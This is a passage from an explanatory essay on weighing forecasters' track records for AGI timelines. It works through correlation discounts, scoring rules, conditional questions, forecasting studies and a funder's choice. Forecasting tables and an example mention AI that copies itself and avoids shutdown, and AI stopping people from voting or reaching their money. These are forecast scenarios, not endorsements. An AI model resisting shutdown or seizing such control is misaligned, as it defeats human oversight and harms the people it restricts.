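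The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030 and will allow a more direct test. The questions cover AGI, spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the software industry's share of the US economy. The institute will then be able to check whether people who were accurate on questions that resolved by 2025 were also accurate five to eight years ahead, instead of only comparing their beliefs.

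## How much weight should a track record get in a decision that turns on one AI question?

Anyone making long-term plans now has to rely on some forecast of AGI, even if it's only their own. An imperfect track record is better than none, since people who ignore records tend to go by fame or confidence instead. But that doesn't settle how much weight a record deserves, and it's easy to give one far too much.

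### Discounting a record

Suppose we measure each forecaster's accuracy in standard deviations from the average, both on the questions in the record and on the target, which is the question the decision depends on. If the two have a correlation of r and a roughly linear relationship, then

expected accuracy on the target = r × accuracy on the record

If Ann's record is 2 standard deviations above average, she is in about the top 2% of forecasters. At r = 0.5, we should expect her to be 1.0 standard deviation above average on the target, and at r = 0.1, only 0.2. If accuracy follows a bell curve, her chance of beating the average forecaster on the target is 88% at r = 0.5 and 58% at r = 0.1.

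For example, suppose Ann expects AGI in 2035 and Bob, whose record is average, expects it in 2055. Suppose the average forecaster is typically off by 15 years, and each standard deviation of accuracy above the average reduces that error by 3 years. If Ann's and Bob's errors are independent, the best combined estimate weights each date by 1/error², where "error" is the forecaster's typical error.

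| r | Ann's typical error | Weight on Ann | Combined date, compared with a simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 years | 50% | Same (2045) |
| 0.1 | 14.4 years | 52% | 5 months earlier |
| 0.5 | 12 years | 61% | 2.2 years earlier |
| 1 | 9 years | 74% | 4.7 years earlier |

The errors are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on their values. At r = 0.1, an outstanding record makes little difference, even though the two dates are twenty years apart. Even if skill carried over perfectly, Bob would still get about a quarter of the weight.

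Nobody has measured r for AGI timing. In the Good Judgment Project, r was only about 0.2 for a single new question, even when that question was of the same kind. It could be higher for the quality of Ann's judgement than for her score on one answer. But a record's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of the record's reliability, as long as luck on one set of questions doesn't carry over to the other. Scores on the four AI questions from the 2022 tournament would have a reliability of about 0.2, which limits r to about 0.45.

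The value of r could be zero or negative. If Ann earned her record by predicting that little would change, and AI then changes quickly, her record could be a reason to trust her forecast less. Better estimates of r should come in 2030, when the tournament's longer questions resolve. Someone could also compare the 5-year and 25-year scores of Tetlock's long-range forecasters, but the result would be rough because there are so few events.

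*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warns that skill at near-term forecasting may not carry over to AGI. It puts some weight on each of five groups, including AI company leaders, researchers and superforecasters. This approach is sensible and suits a low r, but it helps less if the groups share the same mistakes. The review notes that Metaculus users and Samotsvety are both unusually interested in AI, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

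### Scoring questions more like the target

A track record can be more useful when it counts only questions that resemble the target question. In *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, Grilo recommends matching the subject, the type of answer, the method of combining forecasts, and how long before resolution people made them. For AGI timing, that means using date questions about AI that were forecast many years ahead, and scoring the Community Prediction and the Metaculus Prediction separately.

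Few questions pass all four filters, because closer matches mean smaller samples. A compromise is to blend the narrow average with a broader one:

estimate = (n × narrow average + k × broad average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of closely matching questions, and k is the number at which their average score gets as much weight as the broad average. The Community Prediction's Brier score a year ahead was 0.254 on 13 AI questions and 0.145 on all subjects. With n = 13 and k = 20, the estimate for a new AI question is about 0.19, somewhat better than always forecasting 50%. The 20 is a guess, and it should be smaller if scores differ a lot between subjects. The estimate applies only to yes-or-no questions a year ahead, so it would need a further discount for AGI.

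Popular questions may also get less accurate forecasts. In Grilo's data, AI questions with more predictions tended to have worse scores (a correlation of 0.32), and he wondered whether popular questions attract worse forecasters. This could apply to the AGI questions, which are very popular. But he had only 33 AI questions, and the number of forecasters had almost no relationship with accuracy.

### Testing drivers and the links between them

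Forecasters can also split AGI timing into drivers, such as growth in compute and progress in algorithms, and be scored on each. These scores aren't enough because, as the chip shortage example showed, a forecaster can be right about hardware and still be wrong about how it affects the date of AGI.

Changing how a model links the drivers of AI progress can move its forecast more than new data does. When the AI Futures Project updated its model in December 2025, its median date for fully automated coding moved by roughly three to five years from the April model's date. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes most of this change to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, rather than to new evidence. Scores for forecasting chip prices or training budgets wouldn't have shown which version of the model was better.

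Conditional questions can test some of these links. For example, a platform could ask how long METR's time horizon will be at the end of 2028 if training compute grows less than twofold in 2027. If compute grows that slowly and the time horizon keeps rising at its old pace, a forecaster who expected the time horizon to depend closely on compute was wrong about that link, even if she predicted the slowdown in compute.

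The drawback is that a conditional question can't be scored if its condition doesn't come true. If each condition has a 20% chance, a platform would need about 50 questions to get ten results. Nobody can check how much compute AGI requires until someone has built it or come close, so that link would also remain untested.

### Questions that would change minds

A near-term question can be useful even if it isn't much like the long-run question, as long as its answer would change the long-run forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such questions in the project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, or by others in the effective altruism community. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists.

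For eight weeks in 2023, the sceptics and the concerned participants read, argued on a forum and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. An existential catastrophe was defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median chance that AI would cause one by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so the disagreement probably wasn't a simple misunderstanding.

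The participants and researchers proposed about 250 questions, and the researchers collected forecasts on the most promising. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports each group's estimate of the chance of each event and how learning the answer would change the group's estimate of the risk. The table shows six of the questions, all about events by 2030. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

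| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected AI safety researchers change their views | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their views | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
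| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| AI writes academic articles and popular apps by itself | 20% | 21% / 21% | 5% | 0.2% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages over 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The best question for bringing the concerned group and the sceptics closer together was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. Progress in many AI capabilities, including mathematics and writing software, would not have changed either side's estimate much. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outdo people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They disagreed mainly about what happens afterwards. The concerned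 group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

Several good questions together might close more of the gap, but the researchers didn't ask how people would react to combinations of answers. Twenty questions that each closed 5% wouldn't close all of it, because their answers would overlap. The project was also about risk, and capability questions may be more informative about when AGI will arrive, since AGI is itself a level of capability.

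Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much each answer would tell one person. They used entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, which for a probability p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

It is zero when someone is certain and highest at 50%. In one of their examples, a woman puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, which would raise her estimate to 28%, while a no would lower it to 15.7%. The share of her uncertainty that she can expect the answer to remove is

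1 − (0.35 × H(0.28) + 0.65 × H(0.157)) / H(0.20) ≈ 2%

This was about as much as the concerned group's better questions achieved. A question can seem very important and still leave someone almost as unsure as before.

### Conditional trees

Better questions may come from asking people how they expect events to unfold. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for events along the way that would change that number. Each event had to be at least 10% likely. The result is a tree whose branches show how the forecast changes depending on whether each event happens.

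The same method would work for AGI timing. Suppose the two questions in Ann's tree are whether AI will beat human researchers at month-long projects by the end of 2027 and whether AI progress will become three times as fast by the end of 2029. Her tree might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Month-long projects by 2027 | Threefold acceleration by 2029 | Chance of this path | Chance of AGI by 2035 on this path |
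|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15% | 90% |
| Yes | No | 15% | 50% |
| No | Yes | 7% | 70% |
| No | No | 63% | 20% |

Multiplying the probabilities along each row and adding the results gives a 38.5% chance of AGI by 2035. At the end of 2027, Ann should move to 70% if AI can do the projects and to 25% if it can't. By the entropy measure, learning the answer would remove about 13% of her uncertainty. Bob could then put his own probabilities into Ann's tree, as *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* suggests. If his total is still far from hers, he can see which branch causes the difference. If the totals are close but he still disagrees with her, he probably thinks the tree leaves something out.

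McCaslin and colleagues turned their interviews into 75 questions and asked eight superforecasters to rate them. The shortlisted questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative about extinction risk as popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The highest-rated question was whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from voting, travelling, using the internet or reaching their money. Learning the answer would remove an average of 3.55% of a superforecaster's uncertainty, compared with 0.27% for a well-known bet on whether a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029.

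With only eight raters, one person can greatly affect the results, and a single strong opinion helped the top question rank first. The popular questions were also not written to be informative about extinction. Still, a good score on the questions that platforms happen to ask may be weak evidence of accuracy on the ones that matter most. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) explains that the platform now hosts several of the new questions in pairs, so that people can forecast the risk of extinction with and without each event.

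People also may not change their minds as they expect to. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared 77 forecasters' predictions with the results of a trial that tested whether language models help novices with laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with access to the models to complete the three main tasks, but only 5.2% did, slightly fewer than among those without access. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again afterwards, 30 left their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 unchanged, and the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It's hard to say whether that change was too small, because a trial of models from mid-2025 is only limited evidence about the models of 2028.

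### A pilot study of faster AI progress

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used conditional forecasts in a 2025 pilot study to find out which part of an argument people disagreed about. They asked eight people with experience in AI forecasting or research and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

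The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When they assumed that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. METR concluded that observing whether AI reaches this level would resolve most of the disagreement. But that's only true if AI does reach it. Suppose the superforecasters thought there was a 20% chance of that. Their estimate after a no would have to be about 5.5%, so that the two possible estimates average out to 8%. The experts would stay near 20%, and the gap would widen from 12 points to about 14. (This is rough, because medians don't have to average out exactly.)

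The study also covered possible effects of faster progress, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme events, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap didn't close when participants assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration. Most of the experts took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided. Knowing which group was better at forecasting AI research would therefore not tell someone which to believe about its effects on society. METR warns that the sample was small and that some participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

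### A funder's choice

Suppose a funder in 2026 can afford one of two projects. A training programme would pay off in 3 years and a new field of research in 15. Assume that each is worth its full value if it pays off before AGI and nothing if it doesn't. If the research field is worth V times as much as the training programme, the funder should choose it when

V × chance of no AGI by 2041 > chance of no AGI by 2029

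In February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029. The spread of their August 2025 forecast suggests about a 75% chance by 2041. The LEAP experts' answers imply about 24% by 2041. Their published quartiles don't cover 2029, so we can assume 5% by that year. The two sources define AGI differently, but a funder might treat them as rival forecasts of the same event.

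| Forecast | No AGI by 2029 | No AGI by 2041 | V needed to choose the research field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 75% | 25% | 3 |
| LEAP experts | 95% | 76% | 1.25 |

If the research field is worth more than three times as much as the training programme, it is the better choice on either forecast. If it's worth less than 1.25 times as much, the training programme is better on either. In both cases the funder can ignore the forecasters' records. Her choice depends on whom she trusts only if the ratio is between 1.25 and 3, and even then changing the weights she gives the two forecasts often doesn't change the choice. If the research field is worth twice as much, for instance, it is better unless she gives Metaculus more than about 70% of the weight.

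At V = 1.6, the decision is much closer. With equal weights, the funder should choose the training programme, but she should switch to the research field if the LEAP experts get more than about 57% of the weight. Suppose their record beat the Metaculus forecasters' by as much as Ann's beats Bob's. Using the weights from that example, the LEAP experts would get 52% at r = 0.1, which isn't enough to change the decision, and 61% at r = 0.5, which is. The funder's choice therefore depends on how well accuracy carries over to AGI timing, which nobody knows.

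The range also depends on the assumption that AGI makes the projects worthless. If each project kept half its value after AGI, the funder would need to choose between the forecasts only when V was between about 1.1 and 1.4.

80,000 Hours argues that disagreement among experts is no reason to do nothing. If 30% of them said your aeroplane was going to explode, you wouldn't wait for the rest to agree before staying off it. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration likewise thought that a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. But you lose little by staying off a plane, whereas the funder gives up a good project whichever way she chooses.

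She may be able to start the research field with a small grant and decide about the rest at the end of 2027, when she will know whether AI can do month-long research projects. At V = 4, waiting would gain her nothing if the answer only moved her from one of these forecasts to the other, because she would choose the research field either way. At V = 1.6, the answer could change her decision, so waiting might be worthwhile.
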